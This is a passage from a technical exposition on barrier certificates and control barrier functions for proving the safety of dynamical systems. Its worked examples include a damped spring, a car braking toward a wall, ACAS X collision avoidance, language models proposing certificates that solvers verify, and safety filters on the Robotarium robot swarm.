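describe a weight on a spring with friction, where x₁ is the displacement and x₂ the velocity. Suppose that the weight starts within radius 1 of the rest state, so that x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, and that failure means radius 2 or more. Try h = 2 − x₁² − x₂². This function is at least 1 on the initial states and at most −2 on the failure states. Its rate of change is

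ḣ = −2x₁·x₂ − 2x₂·(−x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂²,

which is never negative. The system is therefore safe, and nobody had to solve the equations. The constant 2 could be any number from 1 up to, but not including, 4. With 1, the same calculation shows that the weight never even leaves the disc in which it started.

One example in Prajna and Jadbabaie has an unstable equilibrium inside the initial set, and trajectories that start ever closer to it take ever longer to move away. Computing the reachable states over a finite time therefore can't verify safety exactly. A barrier certificate in the form of a degree-four polynomial did verify it, even with one system parameter known only to lie between 0.9 and 1.1.

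Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 at every state is stricter than necessary for safety, so Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a looser version that requires it only where h = 0. The looser version is wrong as written because, like Nagumo's test, it can fail where the gradient of h is zero. The earlier counterexample, ẋ = 1 with h = −x³, meets all the conditions if the state starts at −1 and failure begins at 1, yet the system reaches failure. Ratschan's *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) requires ḣ > 0 wherever h = 0, so trajectories can cross the boundary only inwards.

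The circular certificate for the weight fails this stricter test, since 2x₂² is zero at the two boundary points where the velocity is zero. A tilted ellipse passes it:

h = 4 − 3x₁² − 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂², with ḣ = 2x₁² + 2x₂².

The ellipse also tolerates model error, because ḣ stays positive on its boundary even if the true (ẋ₁, ẋ₂) differs from the model by a vector of length up to 0.29. With the circle, any outward push at one of the two points makes ḣ negative.

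### Finding a certificate

Checking the weight's certificate took a few lines of algebra, but someone had to find the certificate first. Prajna and Jadbabaie automate this search when the system's dynamics are polynomial and polynomial inequalities describe the initial and failure sets. The engineer picks a template, such as all polynomials of degree four, and a computer searches for the coefficients.

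Each of the three conditions requires some polynomial to be non-negative on some region. Deciding whether this holds is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. *Sum-of-squares programming* instead looks for a way to write a polynomial as a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is easier to find and guarantees that the polynomial is never negative. A polynomial p is such a sum exactly when p = zᵀQz, where z is a list of monomials (products of the variables) and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Finding Q is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve.

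For the weight on the spring, the whole proof fits in three identities:

h = 1 + 1·(1 − x₁² − x₂²)

−h = 2 + 1·(x₁² + x₂² − 4)

ḣ = 2·x₂²

The first bracket is non-negative on the initial states, so h is at least 1 there. The second is non-negative on the failure states, so h is at most −2 there. The factor 1 in front of each bracket is a *multiplier*. In harder problems, the multipliers are sums of squares that the software has to find along with h. Anyone can check the result by multiplying it out.

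However, some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. The standard example, which Theodore Motzkin published in 1967, is x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y². A failed search therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe. The template may have been too small, or a polynomial in the conditions may be non-negative without being a sum of squares.

The version that constrains ḣ only on the boundary is harder to solve because it multiplies h by a multiplier that is also unknown, which makes the problem nonconvex. Prajna and Jadbabaie fix one of the two, solve for the other, and alternate. In their example, a controller switches on when a variable x₁ grows too large, and the goal is to prove that |x₁| never exceeds 5 under disturbances of size up to 1. The first round proved this for disturbances up to 0.005, the second for 0.625, and the third for 1. This method can get stuck before it reaches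 the goal.

Another approach separates proposing h from checking it. Any method may propose h. An SMT solver, which handles logical and arithmetic constraints, then looks for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it finds one, the proposer receives that state as a counterexample and tries again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, h is a certificate. Nobody needs to trust the proposer, since a wrong guess only wastes time. Both this approach and sum-of-squares programming slow down badly as the number of state variables grows.

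### Language models as proposers

Guess-and-check suits language models because they guess well and the check can catch their mistakes. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 systems with one to eight state variables. For 68 of them, the model had to propose a controller as well as a certificate. From a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 systems and GPT-4o solved 17. When the models could consult similar solved problems and received the solver's counterexamples, they solved 90 and 46, respectively. Where the solvers could not handle functions such as sine, the checker could substitute a polynomial approximation, but the proof then covers the approximation rather than the original system.

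*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids such substitutions by passing any conditions the solvers do not settle to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its 105 tasks cover both stability and safety. GPT-5.6 Sol found verified certificates for 81 tasks with feedback and 63 without it. For one system containing cos x₁, the model proposed a controller and the function h = 1 − x₁² − x₂². Solvers confirmed that the controller stayed within its limits and that h had the right signs, but ran out of time on the rate condition. The model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded, showing that ḣ is at least 0.3 everywhere on the boundary.

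The exact check matters for other methods too. Cao and colleagues ran a tool that learns a polynomial stability certificate and then checks it by sum-of-squares programming. The tool solved seven of eight systems by its own criteria, but only three of the seven certificates passed when Cao and colleagues rechecked them under the strict conditions.

Much smaller models can also propose certificates. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, trained one with 0.6 billion parameters on 100,000 artificial problems. They made each problem by first choosing a certificate and then building dynamics that satisfy its rate condition. In the convention used here, the dynamics push the state up the slope of h and add a sideways motion that leaves h unchanged. The model solved 61.0% of 1,000 new problems, compared with 58.7% for FOSSIL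 2.0, a tool that trains a neural network for each system. FOSSIL did better with two state variables (95.2% against 81.6%) and worse with five (24.3% against 50.0%). The test problems were made the same way as the training problems, so I don't expect these rates to carry over to systems that engineers meet in practice.

### When a safe system must have a certificate

If every search for a barrier certificate fails, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe but have no certificate. Converse theorems give conditions under which every safe system has one.

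In discrete time, a barrier certificate exists exactly when the system is safe, as *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) notes. To see why every safe system has one, let h be 0 on every state reachable from the initial states and −1 on all others. A reachable state leads only to reachable states, so h never falls, and in a safe system every failure state has the value −1. This certificate is useless in practice because writing it down requires knowing the reachable states, which the engineer wanted to avoid computing.

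In continuous time, h must also be smooth, and some safe systems have no certificate that meets the strict boundary condition. A simple example is a system that never moves, with starting states x ≤ 0 and failure states x ≥ 1. Any continuous h that is non-negative at 0 and negative at 1 must be zero somewhere between them. Because the system never moves, ḣ = 0 at that point, which violates the strict inequality. The slightest drift to the right would carry this system to failure, so its safety depends on the model being exactly right.

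Ratschan proves that a certificate exists once such cases are excluded. The theorem requires smooth dynamics and three further assumptions:

- The system is *robustly safe*: for some ε > 0, it avoids failure even if its velocity differs from f(x) by up to ε at every moment.
- The initial set and the failure set do not touch, even when each includes its boundary.
- The constraint set is bounded.

The proof starts from the set of all states that the perturbed system can reach. Robustness ensures that an unperturbed trajectory crosses the boundary of this set at most once, and only inwards. The time since the crossing, counted as negative before it, defines a function near the boundary. This function rises at a rate of exactly 1 along every trajectory, and smoothing it gives the certificate. Earlier converse theorems either needed a technical condition from optimisation theory or applied only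 to a special class of dynamics, the Morse-Smale vector fields.

The weight on the spring meets all of Ratschan's assumptions, and the tilted ellipse is one of its certificates. A car that starts on the edge of its viability kernel does not meet them, because any loss of braking force leads to a crash. The theorem guarantees only that some smooth certificate exists. On a bounded region, a polynomial can serve as the certificate, but its degree may be far too high for any solver to handle.

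### Bounding the chance of failure

Some disturbances have no useful bound. If gusts of any strength can occur, even if strong ones are rare, no certificate can rule out failure, but a certificate can still limit its probability. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) introduced certificates of this kind and, for polynomial systems, used convex optimisation to compute both the certificate and the probability bound.

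In discrete time, the certificate is a function W that measures danger, so high values are bad. It must be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 on failure states. From every other state, its expected value after the next step must be no higher than its present value:

E[W(x⁺)] ≤ W(x).

Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a *supermartingale*. The chance that a system starting at x₀ ever fails is then at most W(x₀).

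To prove this, we freeze each run at the moment it fails. The expected value of W at any time is still at most W(x₀). W is at least 1 in the runs that have failed and at least 0 in the others, so its expected value is at least the fraction of runs that have failed. That fraction is therefore at most W(x₀), no matter how long the system runs.

Consider a battery that is ten times as likely to gain a unit of charge in an hour as to lose one, and that fails at zero. With m units left, take W = 10⁻ᵐ. The expected value after an hour is

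(10/11)·10⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ + (1/11)·10⁻⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ = 10⁻ᵐ,

so W does not rise in expectation. A battery that starts with two units has W(x₀) = 0.01, and its chance of ever running out is at most 1%. Of 10,000 such batteries, one should expect no more than 100 to fail. The bound covers the whole future of one run, but it starts afresh with each new run. If an operator resets the battery to two units every day and the days are independent, the bound for 100 days is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

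The calculation assumes that the battery can store any amount of charge. A real battery has a maximum, so a long enough run of losses will eventually empty it with probability 1. The certificate reflects this because W rises in expectation at full charge. With a maximum of ten units, the rise is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour at full charge and zero elsewhere. Adding up the possible rises bounds the chance of failure over a limited time. Over a million hours, or 114 years, that chance is at most 0.01 + 0.00008.

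A *reach-avoid supermartingale* covers both safety and reaching a chosen target set, much as a capture basin does for systems without randomness. W must now fall in expectation by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step until the system reaches the target or W reaches 1. Since W can't go below zero, the expected number of steps before one of the two happens is at most W(x₀)/ε. The chance that W reaches 1 first is at most W(x₀), as before. With W(x₀) = 0.01, the system has at least a 99% chance of reaching the target without failing, and if ε = 0.0001, the expected number of steps is at most 100.

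The stronger condition can give a looser bound. If the battery's target is ten units, 10⁻ᵐ no longer qualifies, because its expected value stays constant. The function 5⁻ᵐ qualifies, because its expected value falls by 4/11 each hour. For a battery starting at two units, it gives a success probability of at least 1 − 1/25, or 96%, while the true probability is about 99%.

### ACAS X: comparing a real system with a proved region

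The largest application of these ideas to a working controller is to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. It chooses the advice from a very large table of scores, which its designers computed by weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alarms. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) judged the table too large to verify directly, so they worked out the situations in which each piece of advice is safe, proved that it is safe in them, and compared the result with the table.

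Failure here is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each advisory, the safe region contains the relative positions and speeds from which obeying the advisory prevents failure. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute (25 ft/s) towards an intruder in level flight and is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. In the model, the pilot pulls up with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 8 ft/s². If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft sinks at most another 25²/(2·8) ≈ 39 feet, by the same formula as the car's stopping distance. Adding the 100-foot vertical threshold, an intruder more than 139 feet below is safe at any horizontal distance. For an intruder closer in height, safety depends on when the two aircraft meet horizontally, and the edge of the region consists of parabolas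 and straight lines.

Jeannin and colleagues proved the regions correct in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. They showed that if the aircraft start in a safe region and every new advisory is safe when issued, no near collision occurs. This holds however the pilot complies, even by climbing faster than advised. Like a barrier certificate, the region excludes failure and the motion cannot leave it. The formulas keep quantities such as the acceleration and the pilot's reaction time as symbols, so the proof still holds if their values change.

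The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 points of the table, apart from one advisory for encounters with several intruders. With a reaction time of three seconds, either the table's advice was provably safe or no advisory was at 97.7% of the points. The other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's advice was not provably safe but another advisory was.

In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet away horizontally is descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would pass each other's altitude well before they met. The table's advisory is not to climb, so the aircraft levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder passes within 67 feet vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers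 began improving. In another case, the table gives no warning although an intruder is descending from 1,000 feet above at a horizontal distance of only 150 feet. An order to descend would prevent the near collision if given immediately, but not if given one second later.

Most of the 15 billion counterexamples are less alarming because the first analysis required each advisory to be safe if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X can revise its advice every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) verified a second set of regions in which an advisory also counts as acceptable if a later one can still correct it. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations.

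The theorem holds for a simplified encounter in which both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, the intruder's vertical speed never changes, and the system knows all positions and speeds exactly. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) object in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that such severe restrictions on the intruder limit what earlier analyses guarantee in real airspace. The comparison also checked only the points stored in the table, but ACAS X interpolates between them in flight and then adjusts the scores for factors such as nearness to the ground.

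Jeannin and colleagues also discussed with the developers how to use the regions in flight. One option was to check each advisory against its safe region before it reaches the pilot, and replace any that fail.

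## Control barrier functions and the safety filter

Checking each ACAS X advisory in flight would turn the safe regions into a *safety filter*, which receives the action of a *nominal controller*, passes it on if it is safe, and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. The nominal controller performs the task and needs no proof. A barrier certificate does not suit this arrangement because it covers one fixed controller, and any change requires a new proof. A *control barrier function* (CBF) instead determines which inputs are acceptable at each state, so any reasonably smooth controller that uses only those inputs is safe.

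### From one controller to any controller

Ames and colleagues credit the first definition of a control barrier function to Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer, who in 2007 extended barrier certificates to systems with a control input. In effect, their condition requires that every state have an available input u for which ḣ(x, u) ≥ 0.

Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 at every state is stricter than safety requires, as is imposing a barrier certificate's condition at every state. For the car approaching a wall, h = d − v²/16 and ḣ = −v + v·u/8. While the car is moving, ḣ is non-negative only if the car brakes at the full 8 m/s², even when the wall is a kilometre away.

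Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada relaxed the condition in a 2014 conference paper on cruise control. The journal version, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016), contains the form most engineers now use. It lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

### The rate condition and its proof

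The theory concerns systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the input enters linearly. Most vehicles and robots fit this form. A continuously differentiable function h is a CBF if, at every state where h ≥ 0, some available input u satisfies

ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the safety margin h may fall no faster than α(h). The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant with units of 1/s. With γ = 1/s, a car with a 35 m margin may lose it at up to 35 m/s, but a car with a 5 m margin is limited to 5 m/s.

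At the boundary h is zero, so α(h) is zero too, and the condition becomes Nagumo's. The set is therefore forward invariant under any locally Lipschitz controller that always picks one of the acceptable inputs, provided that the gradient of h is non-zero on the boundary. For α(h) = γh there is also a direct proof. Multiply h by e^(γt) and differentiate along a trajectory:

d/dt [h·e^(γt)] = (ḣ + γh)·e^(γt) ≥ 0.

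The product h·e^(γt) never falls below its starting value h(0), so

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt).

If the system starts with a positive margin, the margin stays positive. A car that starts with a 35 m margin still has at least 35·e⁻³ ≈ 1.7 m after three seconds, whatever the driver tries to do.

The same inequality also drives the state back towards the set after a disturbance has pushed it out. If h(0) = −5, for instance, then h(t) ≥ −5e^(−γt), and this lower bound rises towards zero. Ames and colleagues consider this recovery important in practice, because noise and modelling errors push real systems out of the set. It works only if some available input still satisfies the inequality outside the set. In the car example no input does, because h < 0 means that it is already too late to stop.

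For closed and bounded sets, the rate condition accepts every invariant set that Nagumo's boundary condition accepts, even though it applies everywhere in the set. Ames, Xu and colleagues show this by considering the fastest fall in h among all states whose margin is at most r. This worst rate never decreases as r grows, and at r = 0 Nagumo's theorem makes it zero or less, so some valid α lies above it. On unbounded sets the argument can fail. Their counterexample has ẋ₁ = −x₂/2, ẋ₂ = 1 − x₁³ and h = x₂ − x₁², which together give ḣ = 1 + x₁h. On the boundary ḣ = 1, so the set is invariant. But at any fixed positive margin, h falls arbitrarily fast as x₁ → −∞, so no function of h alone can bound the rate.

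The 2014 version used B = 1/h, which grows to infinity at the boundary, with the condition Ḃ ≤ γ/B. Substituting B = 1/h gives ḣ ≥ −γh³, which corresponds to choosing α(h) = γh³. Engineers mostly prefer h because B is undefined outside the set and its huge values near the boundary are hard for an onboard computer to handle.

*Steering with Contingencies* (Lishkova, Ong and colleagues, 2026) defines a CBF with a strict inequality, so some input must satisfy the condition with a margin. This keeps the resulting controller continuous.

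### How early to intervene

For the car, the condition −v + v·u/8 ≥ −γh is a limit on the acceleration a = −u:

a ≤ 8(γh/v − 1).

At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 25 m, so h = d − 25. The table gives the limits in m/s² for two values of γ and for a rule that acts only at the boundary of the set.

| Distance | Margin h | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | Boundary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | accelerate at up to 6 | brake at 1 or more | no limit |
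| 45 m | 20 m | no acceleration | brake at 4 or more | no limit |
| 40 m | 15 m | brake at 2 or more | brake at 5 or more | no limit |
| 30 m | 5 m | brake at 6 or more | brake at 7 or more | no limit |
| 25 m | 0 m | brake at 8 | brake at 8 | brake at 8 |

All three rules keep the car in the same set without requiring more braking than the car can deliver, but they differ in how the car approaches the edge of the set. Suppose the driver tries to hold 20 m/s all the way to the wall. The boundary rule applies the brakes fully and at once when the car is 25 m away. With γ = 1, braking starts at 45 m, builds gradually and peaks at about 6.5 m/s². With γ = 0.5, it starts at 65 m and peaks at about 4.6 m/s².

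The lower peak leaves some braking capacity in reserve. If the brakes can deliver only 7.5 m/s² instead of 8, the boundary rule crashes the car into the wall at 5 m/s, as computed earlier. With γ = 1, the same fault has no effect in this example, because the filter never commands more than 6.5 m/s². The drawback is that the filter overrides the driver between 45 m and 25 m, where a later stop would still have been possible. Whether the added margin justifies this earlier intervention depends mostly on how far one trusts the model of the brakes.

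Ames, Xu and colleagues point out that boundary rules also produce discontinuous controllers, which may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth at the edge of the safe set. Nagumo's theorem in its usual form does not cover such controllers because it requires unique solutions.

In discrete time the corresponding condition is h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − s)·h(x), with s between 0 and 1. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes s as a single tuning parameter. At s = 1 the condition only requires the next state to be in the set, as the boundary rule does. Small values of s give early, heavily damped interventions, which suit systems with slow actuators or noisy sensors.

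### The filter as a quadratic program

At most states the CBF condition leaves many inputs to choose from. A safety filter should interfere as little as possible, so it picks the acceptable input closest to the nominal one, u_nom:

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to ∇h·f + ∇h·g u ≥ −α(h).

At a given state, f, g, h and ∇h are constants, so the constraint is linear in u. The objective is quadratic in u, which makes this a quadratic program that small computers can solve hundreds of times per second.

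With a single constraint and no other limits on the input, one can write the solution down. Let c be the vector ∇h·g and let b = ∇h·f + α(h), so that the constraint reads c·u + b ≥ 0. The acceptable inputs fill one side of a plane perpendicular to c. If u_nom is on the right side, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, the nearest acceptable input lies straight across the plane, at u_nom + λc for some λ > 0. Setting c·(u_nom + λc) + b = 0 gives λ = −(c·u_nom + b)/‖c‖², and both cases fit in one formula:

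u = u_nom + c·max(0, −(c·u_nom + b))/‖c‖².

For the car at 40 m and 20 m/s with γ = 1, we have c = v/8 = 2.5 and b = −20 + 15 = −5. If the driver neither accelerates nor brakes, u_nom = 0 and the constraint is violated by 5, so the filter applies 2.5·5/2.5² = 2 m/s² of braking, as in the table.

The formula divides by ‖c‖², which is zero where the input has no effect on ḣ. This is not a problem for a stationary car, because the constraint becomes γh ≥ 0, which holds anyway. In other cases, it can mean that no input satisfies the condition. Limits on the input can also make the condition impossible to satisfy. The next section covers both cases.

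The program doesn't depend on the source of u_nom, which can be a human driver, a hand-tuned controller or a neural network. Researchers have since tried similar filters on language models. The proof does depend on f, g and h, so users must trust the model and the barrier function instead of the nominal controller.

Each additional safety requirement adds a constraint to the program. Requirements can also take the form "at least r of these p conditions must hold". Lishkova and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that heads for one landing site while keeping several others within reach. Their program needs only p + 1 constraints, whereas listing every combination of sites would soon become unmanageable.

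The filter guarantees safety but not progress. A robot whose goal lies behind a long wall drives up to the wall and gets stuck there, because the filter cancels the part of its velocity that points into the wall. It will not reach its goal until something else plans a route around the wall. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) addresses this kind of problem.

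### When the input does not appear in ḣ

With the simpler barrier function h = d, the distance itself, the derivative is ḣ = −v, which does not contain the braking u. The condition becomes −v ≥ −γd, or v ≤ γd, and the filter's choice of u cannot affect whether it holds at that instant.

The *relative degree* of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the input appears. For h = d it is two, since d̈ = u. A relative degree of two is normal for machines whose motors and brakes produce forces, because forces change velocities first and positions only later.

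The standard remedy is to treat the inequality v ≤ γd as a second barrier. Ames and colleagues present it as the *exponential control barrier function*, which Quan Nguyen and Koushil Sreenath introduced in 2016. For relative degree two, define

ν₀ = h and ν₁ = ν̇₀ + p₁ν₀,

with p₁ > 0, and have the filter enforce ν̇₁ + p₂ν₁ ≥ 0 with p₂ > 0. The input appears in ν̇₁, so the filter can act on it. If ν₁ starts non-negative, the exponential argument keeps it non-negative. But ν₁ ≥ 0 means ν̇₀ ≥ −p₁ν₀, so the same argument applied again keeps h non-negative. A higher relative degree needs a longer chain of this kind, and the system has to start in a state where every function in the chain is non-negative.

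For the car, ν₁ = p₁d − v, and the filter enforces

u ≥ (p₁ + p₂)v − p₁p₂d.

With p₁ = p₂ = 1 and a speed of 20 m/s, this requires no braking at 40 m, 8 m/s² at 32 m, and 20 m/s² at 20 m, the edge of the set where ν₁ ≥ 0. An ordinary car cannot brake at 20 m/s². The construction assumes unlimited input, and Ames, Xu and colleagues warn that it may fail when the input is limited. They left the design of barriers for that case as an open question.

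A small enough p₁ repairs the car's barrier. The required braking at the edge of the set is p₁v, so if the car never exceeds 30 m/s, p₁ = 8/30 keeps the required braking within 8 m/s². The set then requires d ≥ 3.75v, which is 75 m at 20 m/s, three times the actual stopping distance. The function d − v²/16 avoids this extra distance because it already includes the speed and braking strength, and its relative degree is one whenever the car is moving.

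The high-order construction suits walking robots. Ames and colleagues simulated a two-legged robot crossing stepping stones, where missing a stone by a few centimetres means a fall. The requirement applies only when the foot lands, but a barrier has to hold throughout the step. They therefore drew two circles and required the moving foot to stay inside one and outside the other, so that it could land only on the stone. These position constraints have relative degree two. Both barrier functions stayed non-negative as the robot walked.

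### Control barrier functions and the viability kernel

A CBF's safe set that lies inside the constraint set is an envelope, so it cannot extend beyond the viability kernel. How much of the kernel it covers depends on how the designer found h.

One method starts from a fallback policy, such as hard braking or a swerve. Let h(x) be the smallest margin to failure that the system would reach if it followed the fallback from state x onward. While the system follows the fallback, h cannot fall, because the smallest margin over the rest of the trajectory cannot be less than the smallest margin over all of it. Ames and colleagues state conditions under which this h is a CBF and the fallback is always one of the acceptable inputs. For the car, full braking gives h = d − v²/16. Gentle braking at 4 m/s² gives h = d − v²/8, which defines a smaller safe set that requires d ≥ 50 m at 20 m/s.

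The safety value function V takes the best of all policies instead of a single fallback. Under the best policy V never falls, so wherever V has a gradient it meets the CBF condition for every choice of α, and its safe set is the whole kernel. In *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, Jason Choi and colleagues built the allowed rate of approach into the computation itself. Without disturbances, their function is

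B(x) = max over policies of ( min over times t ≥ 0 of e^(γt)·l(x(t)) ),

where l is the margin to failure. The factor e^(γt) is always positive, so it can change the size of B but not its sign, and the set where B ≥ 0 is still the viability kernel. Over a finite horizon, the equation for V gains one term:

min{ ∂B/∂t + max over u of ∇B·f(x, u) + γB, l(x) − B } = 0.

The first part must be nonnegative, which is the CBF condition with α(h) = γh. The choice of γ therefore does not shrink the envelope. The equation is hard to solve, and Wabersich and colleagues consider solving it practical only for systems with fewer than about six state variables.

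A two-wheeled Segway has few enough state variables for engineers to compute its safe set on a grid. Ames and colleagues describe an experiment in which "safe" meant leaning no more than 15 degrees from upright, with motors limited to 15 volts. A barrier based on lean angle alone would not have been valid, because it would have ignored the motor limits, the speed and the rate of tipping. The engineers instead solved the Hamilton-Jacobi problem on a grid of 75 × 75 × 75 points and fitted a polynomial to the safe set. The filter took 0.4 milliseconds per decision. When the nominal controller was told to lean beyond 15 degrees, the Segway stayed within the limit only with the filter on. With the filter on, it also stayed upright after a kick that toppled it with the filter off. However, the polynomial only approximates the computed set, so the safety guarantee for that set does not automatically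 apply to the polynomial.

For linear systems with convex constraints, Wabersich and colleagues avoid the fitting step. They take a convex controlled invariant set that contains the origin, and let h(x) be 1 minus the factor that scales the set so its edge passes through x. This gives h = 1 at the origin and h = 0 on the edge of the original set. The construction works because the dynamics are linear, so if some input keeps x in the full-sized set, half that input keeps x/2 in the half-sized one. They tested the filter on an electric motor drive that needs a new decision every 150 microseconds, and the slowest decision took 28 microseconds.

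### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control is designed to hold the driver's chosen speed and to slow the car behind slower traffic. These goals conflict whenever the car ahead is travelling below the chosen speed. Earlier methods for combining a stability goal with a barrier worked only when a controller could satisfy both at once.

Ames, Xu and colleagues made safety a hard constraint and speed a soft one. The state consists of the car's speed v_f, the speed v_l of the car ahead, and the gap D. For safety they used the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in km/h, which gives

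h = D − 1.8v_f.

A second constraint requires the squared error in speed to shrink at a fixed rate. A slack variable lets the program violate this constraint for a penalty, so the car departs from the desired speed whenever that is necessary to keep the gap.

In the simulation, a 1,650 kg car started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, and its driver wanted to go 22 m/s. The car reached 22 m/s when it had room and otherwise settled at the speed of the car ahead, and h never became negative. But the program assumed unlimited wheel forces, and the car accelerated and braked harder than the comfort limit of 0.25 g.

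The second design builds that limit into the barrier. It assumes that the car ahead may brake as hard as it can at any moment and that the following car then does the same. The required gap is the largest value, over the whole manoeuvre, of the gap lost so far plus 1.8 times the following car's current speed. If both cars can brake at a quarter of gravity, a car at 18 m/s behind one at 10 m/s needs about 50 m, compared with 32 m under the simple rule. With this barrier, the car began braking earlier and took longer to reach its chosen speed, but it stayed within the force limits and kept the gap. The version that used h directly produced smoother inputs than the one that used a function growing to infinity at the boundary.

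The guarantee assumes that the following car reacts without delay and that the car ahead never brakes harder than expected. The barrier calculation can safely leave out air resistance, since drag only helps the car slow down.

The same paper treats lane keeping, with a barrier that closely resembles the one for the car and the wall. With y for the sideways distance from the lane's centre and a car drifting outwards,

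h = 0.9 − |y| − ẏ²/(2a_max),

where 0.9 m is the room on each side and a_max, 0.3 of gravity, is the largest sideways acceleration allowed. A car that drifts at 1 m/s must start to correct at the latest 17 cm before the limit. Engineers later ran lane keeping and gap keeping together on a small wheeled robot that followed another one, and Ames and colleagues report that both barrier functions stayed non-negative.

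### The Robotarium

The Robotarium is a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology where people anywhere can run their own programs on a swarm of small wheeled robots. Georgia Tech (2017) opened it to outside researchers free of charge, and Georgia Tech's *Robotarium* page describes a 12-by-14-foot arena with up to 80 robots. It is a good test of the safety filter idea because outside users write the nominal controller.

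Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues (2016), in *The Robotarium*, describe the original design. A user's program runs on the laboratory's server and proposes a velocity û for every robot. For each pair of robots at positions xᵢ and xⱼ, the barrier function is

hᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² − D_s²,

where D_s is the smallest permitted distance, 8 cm in their example. The model treats velocity as the input, so the relative degree is one and the condition is

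2(xᵢ − xⱼ)·(uᵢ − uⱼ) ≥ −γhᵢⱼ.

A quadratic program then finds the velocities closest to the user's that satisfy this constraint for every pair and similar constraints for the edges of the arena.

The number of robot pairs grows from 45 for ten robots to 4,950 for a hundred. One central program took 5.6 milliseconds per step for ten robots but 78 for a hundred, and the latter is too slow for a system that has to update 30 times a second. At most 26 other robots fit within 20 cm of any robot. If each robot considers only these neighbours, its share of the computation takes 5.4 milliseconds even in a swarm of a hundred.

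Some of the first outside users had written algorithms that ignored collisions. A team from the University of Texas at Dallas arranged six robots into a hexagon with a method that treats robots as points. A team from the University of Illinois tested a method for gathering robots in one place even when one of them is malicious. Both teams relied on the laboratory's filter to keep the robots apart.

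The filter was one of several protections. Staff screened applicants by hand, and each program first had to run 50 times in a simulator with random errors. A program that scored well enough there could bypass the filter. The potential damage was also limited, since the robots weighed 60 grams and moved at no more than 10 cm per second.

Ames and colleagues describe a later experiment at the Robotarium in which the filter also kept robots from running out of power. Its barrier function was the energy in the battery minus both a reserve and the energy needed to reach a charging station. The energy needed to reach the station corresponds to the car's stopping distance. Six robots monitored an area for much longer than one simulated charge would last, avoiding two moving obstacles and leaving to recharge when necessary.

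The filtered robots sometimes collided, although Pickem and colleagues called them provably collision-free. In *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed*, Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt (2019) attributed the collisions to effects that the model left out, such as slipping wheels and lost radio packets. By then hundreds of people had run thousands of experiments, and a human operator had to flag every run that had a collision so it could be repeated.

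They treated the missing effects as a disturbance and tightened the constraint by the most that disturbance could reduce ḣ. They assumed that each wheel's speed could be wrong by up to 5 radians per second, where the maximum command was 25. The effect on ḣ is linear in these errors, so the worst case is always at a corner of their range, and the filter has to check only four corners for each robot.

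Emam and colleagues tested both filters by repeatedly sending 22 robots across a circle, so that all their paths crossed in the middle. With the original filter, some pair of robots was closer than the permitted distance for a total of 138 seconds. With the robust filter this never happened, and the average computation time rose only from 4.0 to 4.5 milliseconds. The robust filter's guarantee assumes, without proof, that no wheel slips by more than 5 radians per second. Greater slip can still cause a collision.

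## When a barrier function is valid

The Robotarium collisions came from effects the model left out, but a filter can also fail when its model is exact, because its guarantee requires h to be a valid control barrier function (CBF). Engineers often choose h from geometry, for example as the distance to an obstacle. Such a function is only a *candidate*, meaning it is non-negative on a set of states outside the failure set. It becomes a *valid* CBF once someone has shown that at every state with h ≥ 0, some input within the real actuator limits satisfies the rate condition.

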